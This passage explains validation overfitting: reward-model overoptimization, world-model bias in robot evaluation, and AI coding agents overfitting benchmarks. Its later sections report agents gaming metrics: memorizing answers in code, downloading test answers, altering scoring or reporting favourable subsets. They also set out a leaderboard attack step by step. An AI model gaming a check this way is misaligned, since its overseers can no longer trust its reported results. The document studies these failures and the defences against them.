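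A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant bias, since adding ten points to every prediction would leave it unchanged. The errors do tend to favour success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predictions with a physics simulator over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The predictions of its baseline model followed the line

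predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

so a policy that always failed would get a predicted success rate of about 9%. The excess was largest for weak policies, because the model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Additional training reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1 and left almost no overall bias.

World models can also get the ranking of policies wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models ranked two robot policies in the reverse of their real order when the computing steps behind each prediction were cut to two. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, says that predicted success rates do not always match the real ones but are useful for comparing policies.

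### Sampling more simulators

One part of the problem behaves like validation overfitting. A hand-built physics simulator has parameters, such as mass and friction, whose real values are uncertain. Engineers can sample many sets of plausible values and train a policy to do well on average across the resulting simulators. Each sampled simulator serves as a validation case.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study how much this average overstates what a policy can achieve. Let J(θ, ξ) be the reward that policy θ earns in simulator ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n sampled simulators. Then:

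simulation optimization bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)]

The first term is the winning policy's expected score on the sampled simulators, and the second is the highest average score that any policy could reach over all possible simulators. The difference is never negative because, as in the optimizer's curse, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best policy, whose score is unbiased.

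Adding simulators also cannot increase the bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of n + 1 averages, each leaving out a different simulator. The search must choose one policy for all of these averages. Choosing the best policy for each average separately would give a mean score at least as high, and on average that score equals the winning score from a search with n simulators.

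Suppose half of all possible simulators have slippery floors and half have rough ones. One way of walking scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, and another does the reverse, so each averages 0.5 across all simulators. If the engineers sample one simulator, the winner always scores 1, a bias of 0.5. The average bias falls to 0.25 with two simulators, 0.19 with four and 0.04 with a hundred. But if the real floor is covered in sand, where both ways of walking fail, the winner's simulated score will approach 0.5 as the engineers sample more simulators, while its real performance will stay at 0.

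Muratore and colleagues use these results to decide when to stop training. Their method trains a candidate policy on one sample of simulators and several reference policies, each on a fresh sample. It then compares the candidate with each reference policy on the simulators used to train that reference policy. If the candidate could be performing too far below the reference policies, the method starts again with more simulators.

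They tested the resulting policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that must keep a ball centred and a cart that must balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved the tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. Policies trained on randomized simulators worked in most cases.

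All the policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was wear in a plastic gear, which their simulator did not model. They acknowledge that their estimate of the bias assumes reality lies within the range of the sampled simulators, which nobody can guarantee for a real machine.

### Reward models

The most detailed measurements of optimization against a learned scorer come from language models. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer. Developers then optimize a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

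In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more preference judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

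With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

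reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures the initial benefit of optimizing and β the damage that builds up later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. These similar multiples correspond to very different amounts of search. If best-of-n selection peaked at 1,000 responses, it would take around 50 billion to erase the gain. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so fewer than three times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would erase the gain. Both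 estimates assume that the curves still hold at those distances.

Random noise in the proxy would not produce this decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then:

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. The proxy score is inflated, as in the optimizer's curse, but more optimization never lowers the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but not for very long answers. Gao and colleagues note that noise with an unusual distribution could also contribute.

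This is the best evidence for the third view. Only a minority of tuning searches ended worse than they began, whereas the decline from optimizing against a fixed reward model was regular enough to fit with a curve.

Using a larger language model did not make over-optimization worse. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But this comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

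*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, so removing the separate reward model does not remove overoptimization. Correcting for answer length did not remove it either, although the correction changed how well the models did for a given amount of optimization.

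Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the decline depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in the responses' true quality. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. Doubling a limit set by 1,000 relevant comparisons would take about eight trillion.

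Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose in line with √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, depending on the setting. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gain and does not predict how far the gold score falls when optimization goes on too long.

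### Ensembles, penalties and new data

The usual reply is that these failures come from optimizing hard against one fixed model, and that developers can avoid this in several ways.

Kurutach and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on the same data, giving each network different starting weights and a different data order. At each step of a simulated run, a randomly chosen network predicts what happens next, so the policy cannot rely on the mistakes of any single network. Optimization normally continues only while the policy is improving according to at least 70% of the networks. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, especially on the harder tasks. The full method matched approaches that learn directly from the environment, with about a hundredth of the data.

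The way the networks are combined matters, since averaging their predictions still let the policy overfit on one task. More fundamentally, disagreement reveals only errors that the networks do not share, and networks trained on the same data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reward models have a similar limitation. The title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

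Another approach is to penalize uncertainty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method called MOReL, which alters the learned model so that any step whose outcome is too uncertain leads to a state the agent cannot leave. A policy then gains nothing by entering unfamiliar states, provided the uncertainty estimate is high there. The randomness that Ha and Schmidhuber added serves a similar purpose, and it raised survival in the real game from 193 steps to 1,092.

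Penalizing KL divergence from the original policy was less successful. Gao and colleagues found that adding this penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early can still help, but the proxy score doesn't show when to stop because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

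Collecting new data deals with the cause more directly. If developers run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the model on the results, the model becomes more accurate in the situations the policy now reaches. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit for reward models, assuming its constants stay the same from round to round, but did not test the prediction. Splitting the optimization into k rounds, with fresh comparisons for each, would add βd ln k to the gold score. At the distance where the score from a single round peaks, using two rounds would raise the gain by 69%.

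In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested renewed data collection on robots. They first trained a video world model on 1,500 runs of the original policy and optimized the policy inside it. Then they collected 1,000 runs with the improved policy and used them to update the model. They also started many simulated runs near the points where the policy tended to fail, which kept the runs short and gave errors less time to build up. An earlier method, WMPO, used the same total of 2,500 runs to train one fixed model.

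The table shows success rates in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and on two real robot arms. The LIBERO policies started from either one demonstration per task or the full set of demonstrations.

| Policy | LIBERO, one demonstration | LIBERO, all demonstrations | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 40.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Optimized in a fixed model (WMPO) | 50.9% | 92.4% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
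| Optimized in an updated model (WoVR) | 69.5% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

These results are evidence against the strongest version of the third view. Even a fixed, flawed model improved the policies on average, although the gain on the Piper arm was only three more successes in 90 trials. On LIBERO's long tasks, the fixed model did not improve policies trained from one demonstration, which succeeded 13.8% of the time before and after. The updated model raised their success rate to 35.8%. This is consistent with the theoretical result that errors matter more over long horizons.

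The two methods also use different video models, so updating the model may not explain the whole difference between them. The success rates measure how good the policies became, not how much the model overestimated them. Updating the model also requires running each improved policy in the real environment, which is acceptable for a robot arm folding a towel but not for a policy that might do serious harm.

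Retraining on the policy's own experience does not make a model fully reliable either. *Rollback* (2026) replayed eight failed real attempts in a world model already adapted to those attempts. The average error per pixel still grew from 6.8 in the first quarter of each run to 11.8 in the last.

The kind of training data also matters. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a robot world model on 484 action sequences altered to fail. The released model gave successful and failing sequences average values of about 0.6, only 0.002 apart. Training it on 140 new failures by a policy widened the gap to 0.014, while training it on 140 deliberately altered failures widened it to 0.124. The test favoured the second approach because it also used altered failures, but adding a policy's latest mistakes to the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will recognize other ways to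 fail.

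## Whether a stronger searcher overfits more

Overfitting grew with search in the tuning studies, where programs did the searching, but was small in the benchmark studies, where people did most of it. Automation may not be the reason, because the two groups of studies also scored their candidates on very different numbers of cases. Schröder and colleagues mostly gave their optimizers 500 validation cases or fewer, while competitors in one popular Kaggle contest had 59,657.

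AI agents that write and test machine-learning code help separate the two explanations, because they are automated but work much as researchers do. An agent reads a task description, writes a program, looks at the program's score and decides what to try next. If automation causes the overfitting, agents should overfit however carefully they are scored, but if scoring causes it, the same agent should overfit under one scoring method and not under another.

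An agent's best score can mislead for three reasons. The first is noisy scoring, where candidates face different tests or the scoring code has bugs, so their scores aren't comparable. The second is selection on noise, where the scorer is fair and consistent but uses a limited number of cases, and the search picks or builds on lucky results. The third is deliberate pursuit of the metric, where the agent writes code, such as a list of the answers, that raises the score but cannot work on new cases.

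### Agents in Kaggle competitions

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions. Each agent wrote many solutions and submitted the one with the best validation score. A run earned a medal if the submitted solution would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard. If the agents had submitted the solution with the best test score, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search algorithm.

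So the agents often had a better entry than the one they submitted. But the figure overstates how much they lost by overfitting, because the comparison entry is chosen for its high test score and then judged by that same score. This is the optimizer's curse again, so even a validation procedure that always found the truly best candidate would look worse than this comparison. A tiny change in score can also move an entry across a medal threshold, which magnifies small differences.

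Many of the same researchers then built a new agent system, AIRA2, partly to find out what had gone wrong. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran it on 30 of the competitions, three times each, for 72 hours. Eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own GPU. Each took one or two earlier solutions, usually high-scoring ones, and tried to improve on them. The scoring worked as follows:

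1. Before the search, the researchers split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for a search set and 10% for a selection set. Every candidate in every run used the same split.
2. The agents could see the labels of the training data only.
3. When an agent submitted a solution, a separate program ran it and scored it on the search set. The agent received only the score.
4. The search used these scores to decide which solutions to build on.
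5. At the end, the solution with the best score on the selection set became the entry.

For comparison, the researchers ran AIRA2 the older way, in which each agent chose its own validation split, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own score. The table shows the average percentile rank, the share of other entrants on the original leaderboard that the entry would have beaten.

| Time | With fixed, hidden scoring | With self-reported scores | Difference |
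|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The standard errors are around 4 points, so the differences are too large to be due to chance. With self-reported scores, two more days of search produced no improvement.

### Noise or overfitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from inconsistent scoring and not from agents fitting the validation data. They note that the new system still queried the same search set repeatedly. If fitting that set were the main problem, entries chosen by their search-set scores should have become worse as the search went on, and entries chosen on the untouched selection set should have done clearly better. Instead, ranks kept improving under both rules, and the two rules differed only marginally.

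A single faulty self-reported score can mislead an entire search. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent's code stored the outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the predictions were. A search that ranks solutions by this score will keep this one in first place indefinitely, because no other solution can have a lower error.

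Even without bugs, letting each agent choose its own split can inflate the winning score, as reshuffled splits did in the tuning experiments. In those experiments, a program drew the splits at random, which inflates the score less than letting the agents choose.

The timing also supports the noise explanation. Self-reported scoring already cost 16.5 points after three hours, and only about 3 more by the end. Gradual overfitting should have cost little at first and more later. (Three hours on eight GPUs is already a lot of searching on the lighter tasks, so this isn't conclusive.)

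Results for individual competitions support the same conclusion. With fixed scoring, the average rank fell between 24 and 72 hours in only two of the 30 competitions, by about 2 points in each.

The AIRA2 results are good evidence against serious overtuning, but they don't rule out meta-overfitting, because test performance can improve while the winning validation score becomes more inflated.

The new protocol also changed several things at once. Comparing the search set with the selection set shows that keeping separate data for the final choice added little. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the fixed split, the outside scoring or both, and the experiment can't distinguish between lucky splits, bugs and agents that made their own reports look good.

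Choosing by test score would still have improved the average rank by about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. This gap is small partly because 13 of the 30 competitions ended above the 97th percentile, where a better choice could hardly help. If those 13 contributed nothing, the gap in the other 17 would average about 7 points. As in the earlier study, some of the gap is luck in the test scores.

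Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute. The warning is sensible, because their searches scored relatively few candidates. They estimate that a single-GPU agent can score between 1 and 20 candidates a day on the heavier tasks. At that rate, eight workers would score between 24 and 480 in three days, which is comparable to the 250 queries in the Adult search. We can't tell from this experiment what would happen after a hundred thousand queries to the same search set.

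Within that range, though, strengthening the search helped. The table shows average percentile ranks after 72 hours, all with fixed scoring.

| Version of the system | Percentile rank |
|---|---|
| One GPU | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, each solution written from scratch | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs, building on earlier solutions | 76.0 |
| The same, with a newer language model | 83.1 |

The second row is the closest here to random search because its agents had no memory of earlier attempts. Letting agents build on high-scoring solutions makes adaptive overfitting possible, but it raised their score on data not used in the search by almost 11 points.

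### Thirty-four methods and six models

A much smaller experiment had the opposite result. Running a whole benchmark for AI models that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard is expensive, so Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, looked for a small set of tasks that could predict a model's score on all of them.

In a side experiment, the researchers gave the problem to a coding agent, along with the results of six models on 107 tasks. The agent had to write a method that picks 32 of the tasks and estimates a model's score on all 107 from its results on those 32. The researchers scored each method by fitting it to five of the models, measuring its error on the sixth, and repeating this with each model left out in turn. The agent saw the average error and could revise its method. The researchers also measured the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

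| | Validation error (six models) | Error on the seventh model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.43 points | 3.90 points | 1.47 |
| After 34 candidate methods | 0.01 | 4.00 | 3.99 |

The agent's method nearly solved the problem as measured by validation error, but on a new model it did no better than the method the agent started with.

The validation set was effectively smaller than the number of tasks suggests. A method needs to work for new models, so the six models are the independent cases, and 107 results from one model can't show how another will behave. The brain-recording competition on Kaggle had the same weakness.

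With six models, a method needs to get only 12 numbers right, because the validation error averages two errors per model, one for partial scores and one for tasks completed in full. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, and a great many of them will match those 12 numbers closely by chance. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't prevent this for long, because once the agent revises its method in response to the errors on the left-out models, all six have influenced the design.

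The agent also had the six models' results, so it could have tested ideas on its own between official scores. If it did, it compared far more than 34 candidates.

A single held-out model provides little evidence, and the rise from 3.90 to 4.00 is far too small to show that the search made the method worse. Even if the seventh model is harder to predict than the others, it was equally hard at the start, so that can't explain why the difference grew by 2.5 points. This search produced a lot of meta-overfitting but no clear overtuning. Choosing the final method would have done little harm, but its error of 0.01 was seriously misleading, since its error on the held-out model was 4.00.

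AIRA2 and this experiment both used automated agents that received external scores, and AIRA2 was by far the stronger search. This experiment's weaker search overfit badly because its scores were based on six models. A person who kept revising a method against six models could have overfit in the same way. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their own published method after several rounds of the same leave-one-out scoring.

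### Comparing search strategies

If more sophisticated search caused more overfitting, agents with different strategies should show different gaps between validation and test performance. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with the same language model, code editor and budget of 100 experiments for each. The agents saw only validation scores. After each of the 324 runs, the framework ran a single test on the program with the best validation score.

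The next table shows average results on a scale where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores on a task.

| Agent | How it searches | Improvement on test data | Gap between validation and test improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program or repairs failed ones | 0.178 | 0.027 |
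| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Follows separate ideas in parallel | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The most elaborate strategy, AI Scientist v2, had the smallest gap. Autoresearch, the simplest, was in the middle. Across all runs, the gap had no significant relationship with final performance.

These gaps aren't a clean measure of overfitting. Zou and colleagues take the absolute difference in each run, so a program that does better on the test data than in validation adds to the gap as much as one that does worse. Sampling error alone would therefore produce a positive gap. The average inflation could be at most 2 to 5 hundredths of the scale, and the gaps don't show that there was any. They are small in absolute terms, but OpenEvolve's is 30% of its average improvement.

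That comparison holds the language model fixed, so it tests the search strategy rather than the model's ability. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the agents used different models and strategies. One of the six assignments was to improve a program that works in a computer terminal, with 36 tasks for development and another 53 for the final test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the development score from 58.3% to 75.0% (six more tasks), the highest of the three agents, but raised the test score only from 69.8% to 71.7% (one more task).

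Jin and colleagues give this as their clearest example of overfitting, and it probably is one. But a pass rate measured on 36 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the extra six tasks could easily be luck. On another task, answering questions by browsing the web, the same agent improved more on the test questions than on the development questions. The researchers' own system, Arbor, had the best test score on all six tasks, but it used test scores during the search to decide which changes to keep. Its test scores therefore include some selection effect, so its lead over the other agents is hard to interpret.

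### Two agents in the same loop

Agents can also raise a score by memorizing the answers, which ordinary hyperparameter search cannot do. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, observed this while building part of an app that helps people memorize the Quran. The program had to use a rough automatic transcript to identify which verses someone had recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitation.

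Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each did the job in three separate runs. Both started from a nearly empty file and were told to try one idea at a time and keep it if the score improved. The limit was 30 experiments or an hour. The score added up the errors on 258 recordings, so lower was better. The empty program scored 2.0.

All six runs found essentially the same algorithm. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average score of 0.078. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007.

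Much of Codex's later progress came from memorizing answers. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program contained an entry matching a single garbled transcript to its correct verse. Two Codex runs scored higher than the answer key when the researchers scored the key as if it were a program's output. This was possible because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent.

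The instructions didn't forbid this, and the setup made it easy because there was no held-out data and the scoring report printed the right answer whenever a program got a recording wrong.

For a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the recordings for a final test and told both agents about the test. They also removed the answers from the reports, and they isolated the runs from each other because one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution. The Codex programs no longer contained memorized verse numbers.

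| Average error in the second study | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On the 151 recordings used in the search | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| On the 107 held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| On the held-out recordings, leaving out failures to reject | 0.121 | 0.085 |

In the second row, Codex appears to have overfit more than Claude Code mostly because of one mistake. Askarbekuly and colleagues calculate that its average gap between training and test error was 4.5 times Claude Code's. Only two of the held-out recordings weren't recitation, and each counted for half a point. One Codex run got one of them wrong. Without that mistake, the average gap is 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code.

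The agent that had memorized answers in the first study wrote the more accurate algorithm in the second. The extra experiments that brought its training error close to zero did not visibly reduce its accuracy on new recordings, apart perhaps from that one mistake. The app now uses the best program in place of a hand-built system that had scored about ten times worse on the held-out recordings.

The change in behaviour can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because the researchers changed four things at once. They point out that an agent has much less to gain from memorizing when it can't see the answers and when the final test uses different recordings. The study also ran each agent only three times on one task, which is too little to show that either agent behaves this way in general.

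### Agents that look up the answers

Hiding the labels doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found that only six of those results were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet and built a table matching each test question to its answer. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published method.

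The other four cases were less blatant. In one, the agent trained on a public file that turned out to be the test set. In another, the agent used a ready-made model that had probably seen the test problems in training. A person or an agent could choose such a model without intending to cheat.

The same system had overfit very little in the Kaggle competitions. It was no stronger a searcher here, but it could access the answers.

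Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, saw something similar before and after they tightened their rules. In a pilot study, they gave agents scientific papers with the original code and data, and asked them to improve on the published results. The agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported results for only a favourable part of the test set or used test data to choose settings. Others changed the scoring method or wrote the final outputs directly into the code.

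The researchers then tested four agents on 25 tasks, with fixed data splits and no access to the test data. A separate agent ran each final program. An auditing agent read the runs and found no cheating. It might have missed some, but it caught every known case from the pilot, and auditors built on other companies' models agreed with its findings on the half of the runs they rechecked.

Even with no chance to cheat, the agents improved on the published results by an average of 4% to 10%, depending on the agent. Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as better learning rates and larger models.

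### Which problems grow with strength

The next table sorts the cases by their most likely cause. Some have more than one, especially where poor scoring rules made cheating easier.

| Case | Main cause | What fixed it, or probably would |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that scored themselves, in Toledo and colleagues and in AIRA2's comparison runs | Noisy scoring | One fixed split and outside scoring |
| AIRA2's remaining gap with fixed scoring | Selection on noise, and luck in the test scores | More cases |
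| The task-selection search in Aggarwal and colleagues | Selection on noise | Results from many more models |
| The validation-test gaps in Zou and colleagues | Selection on noise, if they reflect overfitting at all | More cases |
| Claude Code on the terminal tasks in Jin and colleagues | Selection on noise | More than 36 tasks |
| Codex in the first Quran study | Deliberate pursuit of the metric | Hidden answers and new recordings for the final test |
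| Codex's large average error in the second Quran study | Noisy scoring of the final test | More recordings that aren't recitation |
| AIRA2's table of financial answers | Deliberate pursuit of the metric | No access to the answers, and someone to read the code |
| The pilot runs in Zhong and colleagues | Deliberate pursuit of the metric | Clear rules, separate scoring and audits |

Noisy scoring becomes more dangerous as a search tries more candidates, because one false perfect score is enough to ruin the search. Suppose one program in 200 has a bug like the one in the chatbot competition. A search of 20 programs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such program, and a search of 480 would have about a 91% chance. Outside scoring prevents this kind of bug from reaching the search, however strong the search is.

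The number of independent cases seems to affect selection on noise more than whether a person or a program does the searching. AIRA2's fixed scoring is much like Kaggle's, and extensive search did little harm in either setting. Scores based on a few hundred records, 36 tasks or six models were much less reliable. Differences in the number of cases explain much of the disagreement between the tuning studies and the benchmark studies. Search strength still matters, since Bayesian optimization inflated scores more than random search did on the same validation cases. Measuring how inflation changes as an agent improves while the scorer stays the same would settle the question, but none of these agent studies did so.

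Whether an agent deliberately pursues the metric depends on both its ability and its inclination. Finding a dataset online and matching its answers to the test questions takes some skill, so better agents will have more ways to do this. But Claude Code could surely have written a list of verse numbers too, and it didn't in any of its three runs. A scorer that is safe with one agent may fail with another that is no more capable, and testing it with a well-behaved agent would not reveal the weakness.

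## How much a search can learn about the validation data

The number of queries has been a poor guide to overfitting so far. Searches with 62,208 candidates each showed almost no overtuning, while a coding agent overfit badly after only 34. Overfitting may depend more on how much information about the validation data ends up in the selected candidate. A search with a few hundred queries can pick up far more of this information than one with a million.

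### Counting the possible winners

Suppose someone writes a list of M descriptions before anyone sees the validation data. Each description specifies one model completely, for instance as a recipe for training it. The search may then use the validation data in any way at all, provided that it ends with a model on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's score differs from its true accuracy by no more than

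√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent validation cases and δ is the chance of failure one is willing to accept. The proof of this result, which Arora and Zhang describe as folklore, is short:

1. Take one model from the list. The validation data had no influence on it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that its score is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).
2. The chance that at least one of the M models is off by more than ε is at most M times as large, or 2M exp(−2nε²).
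3. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε.

If no model on the list is off by more than ε, the selected model isn't either, however the search found it. Identifying one of M descriptions takes log₂ M bits. The next table gives the limit for 5,000 validation cases and δ = 0.05.

| Bits needed to identify the winner | Possible winners | Largest error in its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.9 points |
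| 8 | 256 | 3.0 |
| 20 | About a million | 4.2 |
| 100 | About 10^30 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | About 10^301 | 26.4 |

More queries raise the bound only if they increase M, the number of models that could win. If a search must end with one of eight settings chosen in advance, the limit is 2.4 points whether it makes eight queries or a million. Both rates for k queries are cases of this bound, with M = k for candidates fixed in advance and M growing exponentially with k for the worst adaptive search.

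*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that M has to include every model the search could have reached if the validation data had been different, not only the models it tried.

The bound guarantees an accurate score when the list is short, but the score can still be accurate when the list is long.

### Combining random guesses

For a search that does learn a lot from few queries, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards. The competitor has to label n cases as 0 or 1, and the leaderboard reports the accuracy of each submission. The attack needs no model and no training data:

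1. Submit k random labelings of the cases.
2. Keep the ones that score at least 50%, which will be about half.
3. For each case, take the label that the majority of the kept labelings give it.
4. Submit the result.

A random labeling of 4,000 cases gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. If only the labelings that score above 50% are kept, they average 50.63%, so each one is slightly more likely to be right than wrong about any given case.

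That advantage is tiny, but it accumulates. Of 500 random labelings, the attack keeps about 250. On any one case, the expected number of correct votes is 126.6 out of 250, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The majority is right if more than 125 votes are correct, which happens about 58% of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the noise grows only with the square root. For k random labelings and n validation cases, the accuracy is roughly Φ(√(k/πn)), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point.

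| Random labelings submitted | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 52.7% | 65.5% | 50% |

The middle columns compare selection with the worst adaptive case. Going from 500 queries to 2,000 adds 0.3 points to the best single labeling and almost doubles the gain from the vote. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 simulated labels, with scores rounded to Kaggle's precision, and also found a leaderboard score far above the accuracy on other labels.

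The attack is barely adaptive. Its k labelings are independent of each other, as in random search, and it uses the scores only in the last step. It is so effective because it combines a little information from each of hundreds of scores, whereas an ordinary search keeps the best candidate and discards most of the rest.

An ordinary search couldn't easily copy this attack, even if it combined its candidates. Every candidate in the Adult search was trained on other records, so none could give the validation records arbitrary labels. The candidates also made similar predictions, so combining their votes would add little to using just one. Mania and colleagues note that the attack resembles selective ensembling, where people combine the models that scored best. This is probably the closest that normal practice comes to the attack.

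### Reporting only improvements

Blum and Hardt also propose a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard compares each submission's score with the competitor's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the competitor learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

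The proof that this works rests on counting the possible descriptions of what the competitor has learned. Such a description need only list when each improvement happened and what the new score was. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 there can be only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions there are. With a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows extremely slowly with the number of submissions k, unlike the error of √(k/n) that the majority vote can produce.

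The majority vote works poorly against the Ladder because, in a run of 500 random labelings, only about seven will beat all the earlier ones, and the margin rules out some of those. The competitor therefore has only a handful of useful votes to combine, instead of 250. In the simulation, an attack adapted to the Ladder inflated the score by no more than one would expect from picking the best of k random labelings.

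Withholding the other scores seems to do honest competitors little harm. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, the Ladder produced nearly the same top ten as the real leaderboard, and the few differences were not statistically significant.

They suggest that this could explain why overfitting is often mild even where nobody uses a Ladder. A researcher who checks only whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the algorithm. Many of the coding agents in the earlier studies followed a similar keep-if-better rule, but they could also see the scores of their failed attempts, and nothing prevented them from using those scores.

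The Ladder's guarantee covers only one sequence of submissions, which is a weakness for automated searches because they are easy to run in many copies. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Parallel workers that pool their results would therefore need to share a single Ladder.

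### Why ordinary searches learn so little

Several other explanations for mild overfitting are detailed enough to check. They are compatible, but the mechanisms they describe would not all limit overfitting in the same searches.

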